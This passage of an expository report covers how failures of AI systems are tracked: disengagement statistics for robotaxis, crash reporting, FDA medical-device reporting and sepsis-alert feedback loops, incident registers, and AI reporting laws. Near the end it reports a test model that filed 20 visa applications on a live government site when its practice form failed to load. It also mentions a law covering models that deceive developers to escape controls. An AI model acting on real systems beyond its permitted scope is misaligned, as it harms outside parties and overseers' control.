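φ = [Σ (observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters)

which should be close to 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so typical deviations from the trend should have been about three. Its φ was 2.03, which corresponds to deviations of more than four.

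The correction is to multiply the standard error of β by √φ. The intervals in this table follow from the corrected errors:

| Company | β | φ | Corrected standard error | 95% interval for the monthly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | −3.6% to +5.5% |

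Waymo's trend was borderline even before the correction, when the standard error was 0.011 and β was just under two standard errors below zero. With the corrected error of 0.016, β is only about 1.3 standard errors below zero, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers advise continuing to monitor the trend and not reporting progress. Over the two years, the interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30%, so Waymo may still have improved.

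Widening the errors allows for overdispersion without explaining it. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may cluster in certain months, or that the mix of cars and routes may have changed. In the earlier analysis, the flexible curve fitted much better than any of the simple formulas for Waymo and Pony AI, the two companies with a high φ, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The curve made little difference for Cruise and Zoox. Some of the excess variation at Waymo and Pony AI may therefore be real rises and falls in the disengagement rate, which a steady monthly trend can't follow. A new software release or a move to harder streets could cause these changes, but the reports don't show the cause.

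### California's rules since April 2026

California approved a new set of rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced, and they abolished disengagement reports. In California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or discretionary and have little to do with safety. Companies must now file these monthly reports on their test vehicles instead:

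| Report | When it applies | Details include |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Date, time, coordinates, cause |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle's system stops driving and leaves it immobile | Date, time, coordinates, vehicle identification number, speed limit, any manual intervention |
| Hard braking | On a road with a limit of at least 35 mph, the vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s | Date, coordinates, vehicle identification number, the object that triggered the braking, its distance and closing speed |
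| Mileage | Every month, even if the company did no testing | Miles in autonomous mode under each permit |

The reporting duties start 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, the duties began in late August 2026, so there is little data yet.

The new definition no longer counts takeovers made only out of caution, but the company must now decide whether a malfunction caused each takeover. If a driver takes over because the car is passing a cyclist too closely, the company might report degraded performance or might argue that the car was working as designed. The definition is also narrower, so there will be fewer system failures than disengagements, and joining the old series to the new one would show a false improvement.

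The hard-braking report depends less on judgement, since a computer can apply its thresholds. But hard braking isn't always a fault, as when a car stops sharply to avoid hitting a child. The DMV raised its original threshold partly to exclude such cases.

The California DMV had considered a much more detailed form. Its *Express Terms* (2026), a draft from January, contains wording for disengagement reports that list the software version, a primary and a secondary cause, and whether the fault lay in mapping, perception, prediction or motion planning. For a hardware fault, the company would have had to name the component. The system-failure report that replaced this form asks for the type of software or hardware issue, but the DMV's description of its fields does not mention the software version or the vehicle's identification number.

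The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies explain what contributed to each braking event and how they had fixed the cause, because every event would have needed manual review. It can still request these details about a particular incident, but the routine data don't record corrective action, which military procedures such as FRACAS require in failure reports.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The company must respond within 72 hours. The notices can cover mistakes that the company didn't detect, but only where an officer is present to see them.

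### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has collected crash reports under a Standing General Order since June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave one out just because the system handed control back at the last moment.

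At first, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it. Serious crashes included those in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days and narrowed the order's scope. Companies report minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly, and since the amendment only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed. Crash counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

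The reports include the vehicle, place, weather, speed, injuries and software version, and a written account of the crash. But a company can claim that three of the most useful fields for finding a cause are confidential: the software version, the written account, and whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions. NHTSA then leaves them out of the public data.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A robotaxi operator receives data from its cars all day and will notice a scraped bumper. A car maker may learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so its system can look safer just because the company hears about fewer crashes.

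California's new rules partly fill the gap in mileage data. Companies testing there must also send the state their federal reports of crashes in California, and analysts can compare these with the monthly mileage. The state will keep requiring these reports in their June 2025 form even if NHTSA withdraws its order. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to report safety problems after the vehicles enter service.

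### Waymo and the school buses

Serious failures don't always cause a crash. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. Passing a school bus is illegal when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles between the start of the school year in August and 20 November. Five happened in November, after Waymo told the district about software changes meant to solve the problem.

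In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed in November. The district continued to report illegal passes after the recall, and in January 2026 the federal National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

The federal crash order would not have revealed these failures, since the vehicles hit nothing. California's disengagement reports would not have revealed them either, because the events took place in other states and a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no test driver to take over. The Austin cases became known because the district's buses carry cameras.

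Checking this fix should have been much quicker than checking one for a rare failure, such as a delivery robot hitting a bus shelter. The robotaxis illegally passed stopped buses 19 times in about 13 weeks, or roughly 1.4 times a week. If an update had changed nothing, the chance of three weeks without a violation would have been about 1.5% (e⁻⁴·²), assuming violations occur independently and the robotaxis meet as many stopped buses as before.

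Further violations occurred after the update, so it had not eliminated the failure, though it might have made it rarer. Testing this would require comparing the number of violations per stopped school bus the robotaxis met before and after the update. The district's cameras recorded only its own buses, but Waymo could look for these encounters in its driving logs.

### Whether the reports could separate the causes

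Suppose a company's disengagement rate doubled in June. That month it began testing in a foggier part of the city and sent new software to every car, and its oldest lidars reached two years of service. The new surroundings, the software or worn parts could explain the rise. The old California reports would have helped more in checking some of these causes than others.

If the fog were responsible, many of the new disengagements should be in the foggy district. But without mileage by district, an analyst couldn't rule out that the cars were spending more time there.

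The software is harder to test because the reports didn't give its version. And as with the delivery robots' update, no cars stayed on the old version for comparison.

The reports were most useful for studying wear, because they identified each car and gave its monthly mileage. An analyst could add up each car's test miles and compare heavily used cars with newer ones in the same month, when all of them ran the same software. The comparison would be misleading if the company sent its newest cars to the hardest streets or had already replaced the lidars on the old ones. It would also require far more disengagements per car than Waymo or Cruise reported. If the new system-failure reports don't identify the car, analysts can't make this comparison for test vehicles with a driver.

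Even a car known to be faulty may have several faults in sequence. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that begin in one part of the system from errors passed on by an earlier part. For example, heavy rain might blur a camera image, so that the detector misses a car and the system then misplaces it on its map. A disengagement report records only the takeover at the end. The researchers therefore used a driving simulator, where they could add noise to the images or delete lidar points at chosen moments and follow the resulting errors. An investigator would need time-stamped logs from the camera, the detector and the mapping software to do the same for a failure on the road, and California's disengagement reports never included them.

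## Monitoring medical AI as patients and practice change, 2018 to 2026

Hospitals use AI to read scans, warn of infections and predict which patients will get worse. These programs can lose accuracy as patients and treatments change. Their mistakes are also harder to notice than a robotaxi passing a school bus. If a program overlooks a tumour, the patient may find out a year later, when it is hard to tell whether the program, the scanner or the doctor was at fault.

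In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI software as medical devices. It had authorised 950 devices with AI functions by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The FDA learns about their failures mainly through a reporting system it built for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

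### How a failure reaches the maker and the FDA

A program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans might mark a scan as clear although the patient is bleeding. If a radiologist reading the same scan notices the bleed and alerts the ward, and the patient is fine, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone about the program's mistake.

If the radiologist also misses the bleed and the patient dies, the hospital has to consider whether the program may have contributed. Under FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals must report such deaths to both the agency and the maker. They must report serious injuries to the maker, and can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

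Makers have wider duties and must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, gives the deadline as 30 calendar days after the maker becomes aware of the event, or five work days if the event requires urgent action to protect the public. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

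It is unclear whether the overlooked bleed counts as a malfunction. If the maker promised that the program would find 90 out of 100 bleeds, this may be one of the ten it was expected to miss. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. The prediction may still be right, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the device predicts 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with it. Discovering this requires looking at all 100 cases together, but each report to the FDA covers a single event.

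Doctors may also stop looking at a program that doesn't help them. They would have little reason to report this, and the maker might never hear of it.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to the reports in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports: 857 of malfunctions, 84 of injuries and two of deaths. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that DarioHealth sells directly to consumers.

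The paper also claims that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its own table contradicts the 98% figure, because the four product codes (FDA device categories) with the most reports account for only 82%. It is therefore doubtful whether reports on AI devices are unusually concentrated.

These two products may be no worse than others. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, and the two makers may be more conscientious about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor reports were due to user error, such as using an expired test strip. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to deliver emergency alerts to the right people.

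Many reports also lack information that an investigator would need:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since the paper's own counts come to 610 of 943 reports, or 65%. Even at 65%, these gaps rule out most comparisons between causes. An analyst can't check whether failures cluster at one hospital without knowing the location, and will struggle to connect them to a software update or a change in patients if the date is missing.

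The event categories can also mislead. Both reported deaths were of people using the glucose monitor, but neither report contained any sign that the device was involved. Another report, filed as an injury, concerned a heart patient who received a false negative result from HeartFlow, a service that analyses heart scans. The company traced the error to a human analyst and found no fault in its software.

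The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* warns that these reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it, partly because many events go unreported and nobody has verified the device's role. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a study of medical devices in general, which found that the FDA had let some companies file incomplete, inaccurate or late information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result.

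The agency launched a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) reports that the database was due to take in device reports by the end of May, but in June Emergo by UL, a consultancy, still described that step as yet to come. Reports should appear sooner and be easier to search in the new system. It doesn't change what companies have to report, so it won't show how many times a device has been used or capture a loss of accuracy that nobody has noticed.

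### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Within a few weeks, the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients hospitals treated. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients stopped coming, and their wards filled with people who had a new disease.

Many American hospitals were using a program from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program repeatedly calculates a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an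 alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Cancelled operations alone can't explain this rise. If nine out of 100 patients trigger alerts and 35 of the patients without alerts stay at home, the share with alerts rises to 9 out of 65, or about 14%. The rest of the rise must come from new patients who triggered alerts more often, or from existing patients becoming sicker.

The study counted alerts without checking whether they were correct. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but nurses and doctors had to respond to all of them when they were already overstretched. Finlayson and colleagues reported in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off in April 2020. The hospital could act within weeks because staff saw the alerts. If the program had issued too few alerts instead,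 the hospital might have taken much longer to notice.

Hospitals were using the Epic program without FDA authorisation as a device, so the FDA's reporting system was not set up to catch this problem either.

### Chest X-rays that changed while accuracy held

A hospital could also miss a change if it monitors only a model's accuracy. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 emerged, from a hospital system with three sites in Mississauga, Canada. They used a classifier to detect 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and tracked both its accuracy and changes in the X-rays.

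To compare X-rays from two periods, the researchers first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. One method used a compressed version of the image, another used the classifier's outputs, and a third combined the two. A statistical test then estimated whether the recent lists could plausibly come from the same population as the older ones. These comparisons detected a change during the pandemic, but the classifier's overall accuracy changed little. Each method's ability to detect a change depended heavily on the number of images and the kinds of patients.

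Accuracy can stay steady partly because COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings. If the classifier correctly marks cloudy areas in a COVID-19 patient's lungs, its output is scored as fully correct, although the doctor now needs to know whether the new virus caused them. Average accuracy can also stay steady when results worsen for one group of patients but improve for another.

Steady accuracy may also mean that the change was harmless for this classifier. As in the music streaming experiment, the size of an alarm is a poor guide to the damage. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026), a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, treats disagreement between the measures as a separate question of which aspect of the data has changed and what response that would justify. A hospital in March 2020 could reasonably have had radiologists check a sample of the new X-rays before deciding whether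 to keep the classifier running.

### Detecting harmful shifts and retraining in response

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect harmful data shifts and correct for them. They used a model that warned of deaths in hospital and the records of about 143,000 adults admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their monitoring avoided label delay by comparing new patients' data with older data, without waiting to learn who had died. Such alarms don't measure harm, so the researchers also checked the model's performance under each kind of shift.

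They found shifts linked to patients' age and sex, the type of hospital, where patients had been before admission, and certain laboratory tests. They then tried two repairs. First, they took a model trained elsewhere and continued training it on data from the type of hospital where it would be used, which helped some types of hospital more than others. Second, they retrained the model whenever the monitoring raised an alarm, which improved its performance during the pandemic.

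The second result supports retraining in response to change rather than on a fixed schedule. But the team ran the test on past records that ended a few months into the pandemic, and no doctor acted on the model's warnings. In a working hospital, staff respond to warnings, and their response changes the data that the next model is trained on.

### How a working alert comes to look false

Suppose a sepsis program raises 100 alerts in a month. Without treatment, 60 of these patients would develop sepsis. Doctors treat all 100 early, and the treatment prevents half of the cases. The hospital's records then show only 30 cases of sepsis:

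| | If nobody had been treated | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 60 | 30 |
| Alerts that look false | 40 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 60% | 30% |

Of the 70 alerts that look false, 30 led doctors to prevent sepsis. A more effective treatment would make the program look even worse, and if doctors prevented all 60 cases, every alert would look false.

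The program also appears to miss a larger share of cases than it does. If another 20 patients develop sepsis without an alert, the program identified 60 of the 80 patients at risk, or 75%. In the records, it identified only 30 of 50, or 60%.

The same records could come from a bad program and a treatment that does nothing, in which case only 30 of the 100 patients were ever going to develop sepsis. The hospital can't distinguish these two accounts by studying the records more closely, because both would produce the same numbers.

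A program's alerts can also make it look more accurate than it is. Hospitals often identify sepsis in their records partly by whether a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with a harmless fever, the patient may meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert counts as correct.

This problem mostly affects programs that predict events doctors can prevent. It matters much less for the brain scan program, because treating a bleed doesn't remove it from the scan.

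### Retraining on the altered records

If the hospital retrains its sepsis program on these records, the program learns that patients of this kind have a 30% risk. Suppose it alerts staff only when the risk is above 50%, and that doctors give early treatment only after an alert:

| Version | Trained on | Estimated risk | Alert? | Sepsis cases per 100 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Patients without early treatment | 60% | Yes | 30 |
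| First retraining | Patients treated after alerts | 30% | No | 60 |
| Second retraining | Patients who got no alerts | 60% | Yes | 30 |

The first retraining doubles the number of sepsis cases, and the second reverses that increase. Mixing equal amounts of old and new data wouldn't help here, because the estimate would be 45% and the program still wouldn't raise an alert.

The harmful version would score better on an ordinary accuracy test. In the most recent records, 30% of these patients developed sepsis, so the retrained program's estimate of 30% looks perfect and the original's 60% looks far too high. The hospital would discover the harm only after installing the new version.

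Vaid and colleagues simulated a more realistic version of the problem in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023). They used data from about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two American health systems and models that predicted death or kidney injury. They assumed that staff acted on some alerts and that some of their interventions worked, and changed the recorded outcomes accordingly.

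After a single retraining, the models' specificity (the share of patients without the event who correctly get no alert) fell by 9% to 39%, with the threshold set to catch 90% of events. Using one model could also distort the data used to train another. A model that predicts deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained after a kidney injury model had been in use. The size of the effect in a real hospital depends on how often staff follow the alerts and how well the treatment works, and the study had to assume both.

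### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random, which creates a control group like those some teams in the focus groups kept. If the sepsis program raises 1,000 alerts and the hospital withholds 100 of them, about 60 of the 100 patients affected will develop sepsis. That rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%, would show that the program is still good. But 30 of the 60 would have avoided sepsis if their doctors had received the alert.

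Few hospitals would randomly withhold an alert they know to be useful. Doing so is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the alert helps, as with a newly installed program, because it then resembles an ordinary clinical trial.

A hospital can estimate the effect of alerts without withholding any alerts by comparing patients just below the alert threshold with patients just above it. If the threshold is 50, a patient who scores 49 is probably about as sick as one who scores 51, but only the second triggers an alert. If sepsis is less common just above the threshold, the alerts are probably preventing it. The comparison needs many patients with scores close to the threshold, and it doesn't show how well the alerts work for patients at very high risk.

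Analysts can also try to correct for treatment if the hospital records who received it and when. Studying only the untreated patients would mislead them, because if doctors treat the 70 sickest of the 100, the other 30 will do better than the whole group would have done without treatment. The analysts would have to account for everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, including impressions the doctors never recorded.

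Alternatively, doctors can review a sample of alerts and judge whether each patient was becoming septic. This puts no patient at risk, but it takes doctors' time, and they have to guess how a treated patient would have done without treatment.

Finally, the hospital could retrain only on records from before it installed the program. The program did not influence those records, but they become more outdated every year. If the hospital installed the program in 2018, the records it used for retraining in 2026 would all predate COVID-19.

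### What the FDA now asks of makers

The FDA has asked for ideas on monitoring more than it has set requirements for it. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), issued on 30 September, asks how makers, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions include which data sources they rely on, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance falls. Neither this document nor a second paper that the FDA issued in August 2026 creates any duties.

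That paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that generate text or other open-ended output. These devices are hard to test fully in advance because users can ask them almost anything. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency suggests repeating standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorising a device in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

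In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will make this trade. The agency has allowed for something similar in earlier guidance, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do it. She also points out that under current quality rules a design change triggers new checks after release, but a device's performance can decline even if its design stays the same.

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In October 2026 the FDA listed its guidance priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). They include a final version of its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

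### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has a working procedure for device updates. Normally a maker must apply again before significantly changing a device, which discourages frequent retraining. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA approves them along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices two years later.

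A plan has three parts. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the brain scan program, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner models. Each new version would have to find at least as many bleeds as the old one on a fixed set of 500 test scans, without raising more false alarms. Only a version that passed could go straight to hospitals. If the maker also wanted the program to detect tumours, the maker would need to submit a new application.

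The reliability of the plan's test depends on its data. If a sepsis program's plan compared versions on recent hospital records, the harmful version in the example above would pass easily. The plan would need to require either test data that earlier alerts have not altered or a method of correcting for the alerts' effects.

Plans also cover only changes that the maker foresees and controls. Many generative devices rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. A hospital's device could then behave differently although neither the hospital nor the device maker has changed anything. In its 2026 paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect such updates and evaluate their effect on safety.

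### Monitoring by hospitals or by makers

Hospitals have information that makers usually lack, such as which patients turned out to be ill, when a laboratory switched to a new test and whether doctors still use the program. Results also differ between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) examined the second version of Epic's program on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The chance that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without ranged from 82% to 92%, and a large share of its alerts were false. The paper advises each hospital to check the program on its own patients.

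However, a single hospital may see too few cases to do this well. Suppose it scans 50 patients with brain bleeds a year, and the program's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%. Expected misses rise from five to ten a year. If the hospital investigates whenever it counts ten or more misses in a year, it will raise a false alarm in about 2.5% of years without a decline, but it will notice the real decline only 56% of the time. Smaller hospitals would do worse, and many have nobody trained to run such checks.

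A maker with 20 such customers could see 1,000 bleeds a year. If the program declined everywhere, misses would rise from about 100 to 200, which chance could not explain. But if it declined at only one hospital, the total would rise from about 100 to 105. To notice that, the maker would have to examine each hospital separately, and it would then have as few cases to work with as the hospital does.

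The maker also knows which version each hospital runs and how the program was trained, and only the maker can repair it. Placing the duty on makers spares hundreds of hospitals from repeating the same work. European law, including the EU AI Act, requires makers to monitor their products after sale. But a maker needs hospitals to share patients' outcomes, which raises privacy concerns, and it has a commercial interest in not finding problems.

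Hospitals could record outcomes and local changes in a common format, and the maker could pool them while keeping each hospital's results separate. Methods for dividing a loss of accuracy among its causes could then use these data. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* argues for a coordinated programme within health systems that combines several kinds of monitoring and maintenance, including steps taken before performance falls, though hospitals would still have to pay for such a programme.

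An independent body could also pool the data. In November 2026 the head of ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, said the organisation had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable. It had also opened its existing network for reporting device problems to reports about AI, and had begun to receive them.

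No matter who monitors a program, someone at the hospital needs the authority to switch it off. ECRI's head urged hospitals to decide before installing a program who has that authority and who may declare the program safe to use again. The maker can warn of a fault, but a warning helps only if the people running the system know what to do about it, as with the Patriot batteries at Dhahran.

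## Incident registers and legal duties to report AI failures, 2020 to 2026

Regulators collect reports of failures in automated vehicles and medical devices. In most countries, no regulator did this for chatbots, hiring software or image generators until recently, so the fullest public records of their failures are registers compiled from the news. The European Union, California and New York have now passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents.

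### Registers compiled from the news

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Members of the public submit media reports about harm from an AI system, and editors, some of them volunteers, review and index each one (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, 2024). By September 2023 the database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents, about five per incident. A similar register, AIAAIC, had more than 1,100 entries by July 2023, but it classifies harm differently, so the two are hard to compare.

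The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, launched its AI Incident Monitor in 2023. The monitor crawls the web for media reports of incidents and classifies them (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

The OECD's count of AI incidents rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). AI systems may have failed more often, more people may have used them, or journalists may have written about them more. News articles almost never include how much a system was used, so nobody can turn the count into a rate.

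A single entry in an incident register can cover one event or hundreds. Volunteers submitted thirteen incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and June 2023. One was a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, and another was a federal investigation of accidents linked to Tesla's Autopilot, which by then covered more than 736 reported crashes.

News reports are a poor source on causes too. A journalist can quote a chatbot's dangerous diet advice but rarely knows which version of the model produced it, what instructions the operator had given it, or whether anyone had changed the software the week before. Wei and Heim add that people who do know these details seldom contribute to the AI Incident Database, since most of its top contributors come from civil society.

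Failures that harm nobody are mostly missing from incident registers. If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine and the user notices, there is no news story. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, think that incidents reported in the media are probably a small fraction of the total. The registers can still show a developer that a kind of harm has happened at least once, which may be enough reason to test for it.

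### NASA's reporting system for aviation

People who want AI companies to report failures voluntarily often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that the airline discussed only internally. In December TWA flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA decided to collect such warnings but expected more reports if another agency handled them, because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence. NASA has run the system since April 1976, according to *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter.

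Anyone can file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. Suppose a pilot climbs 500 feet above her assigned altitude and fills in the online form, which has a strip at the top for her name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her to clarify something. NASA then returns the strip to her as a receipt, removes anything that could identify her, and destroys the original. The analysts are not allowed to have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

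The pilot gets two kinds of protection, both set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may not use her report to take action against her. If it learns of the climb another way, for example from radar, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

- she broke the rule inadvertently
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
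- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years
- she filed within ten days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names still on them.

NASA has no power to fix anything itself, so it alerts those who can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move an X painted on the pavement that could be hard to identify in bad weather. The airport did not need to know how often pilots had misread the X to decide that it should be clearer.

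The system's counts don't reliably show how often incidents happen. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. Over a longer period they rose from about 400 a month when the programme began to 8,841 a month in 2023. This rise reflects easier filing rather than a matching increase in danger, and airlines can now pass on copies from their own reporting systems. The offer of protection also skews which events are reported, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to file than one who only saw something odd.

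Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify them.

Confidentiality makes it harder to find causes. NASA removes or generalises dates and times from reports, and in earlier years it also removed the aircraft's make and model. Such details can reveal a common cause, as serial numbers did for the radar's power supplies, but a pilot may not give them unless she trusts NASA to delete them.

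### Who must report, and when

Wei and Heim surveyed the law in July 2025 and found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's rules, which date from August 2023, concern illegal content. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
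| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
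| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Injury or death from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
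| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Close to California's | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | State government, through an office in the Department of Financial Services |

California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. The EU has postponed its duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55 of the AI Act.

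Suppose that a program for screening job applications begins to reject most applicants over 50 after an update. Under the European rules, an employer who notices would have to tell the provider. The provider would have to report the incident once it established that its program caused the unlawful rejections, or that this was reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. It could send an incomplete report first. It would then have to investigate and take corrective action, and to inform the authorities before changing the program in a way that could hide the cause. Military contractors follow a similar rule when they hold a failed power supply for inspection.

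Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the program's performance throughout its life, even before anything goes seriously wrong. This includes data that employers supply. If the provider tracked rejections by age, it might notice the problem within weeks. High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and those logs could show how many applications the program had processed. The provider could then calculate a rate, although Article 73 does not require it to include one in an incident report.

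California requires developers to report a much narrower range of incidents. If a chatbot gives thousands of people bad tax advice, its developer does not have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Theft of a model's weights must be reported only if someone is hurt or killed as a result.

### Incidents that fall outside the triggers

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. California's law probably would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model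 deceived its developer.

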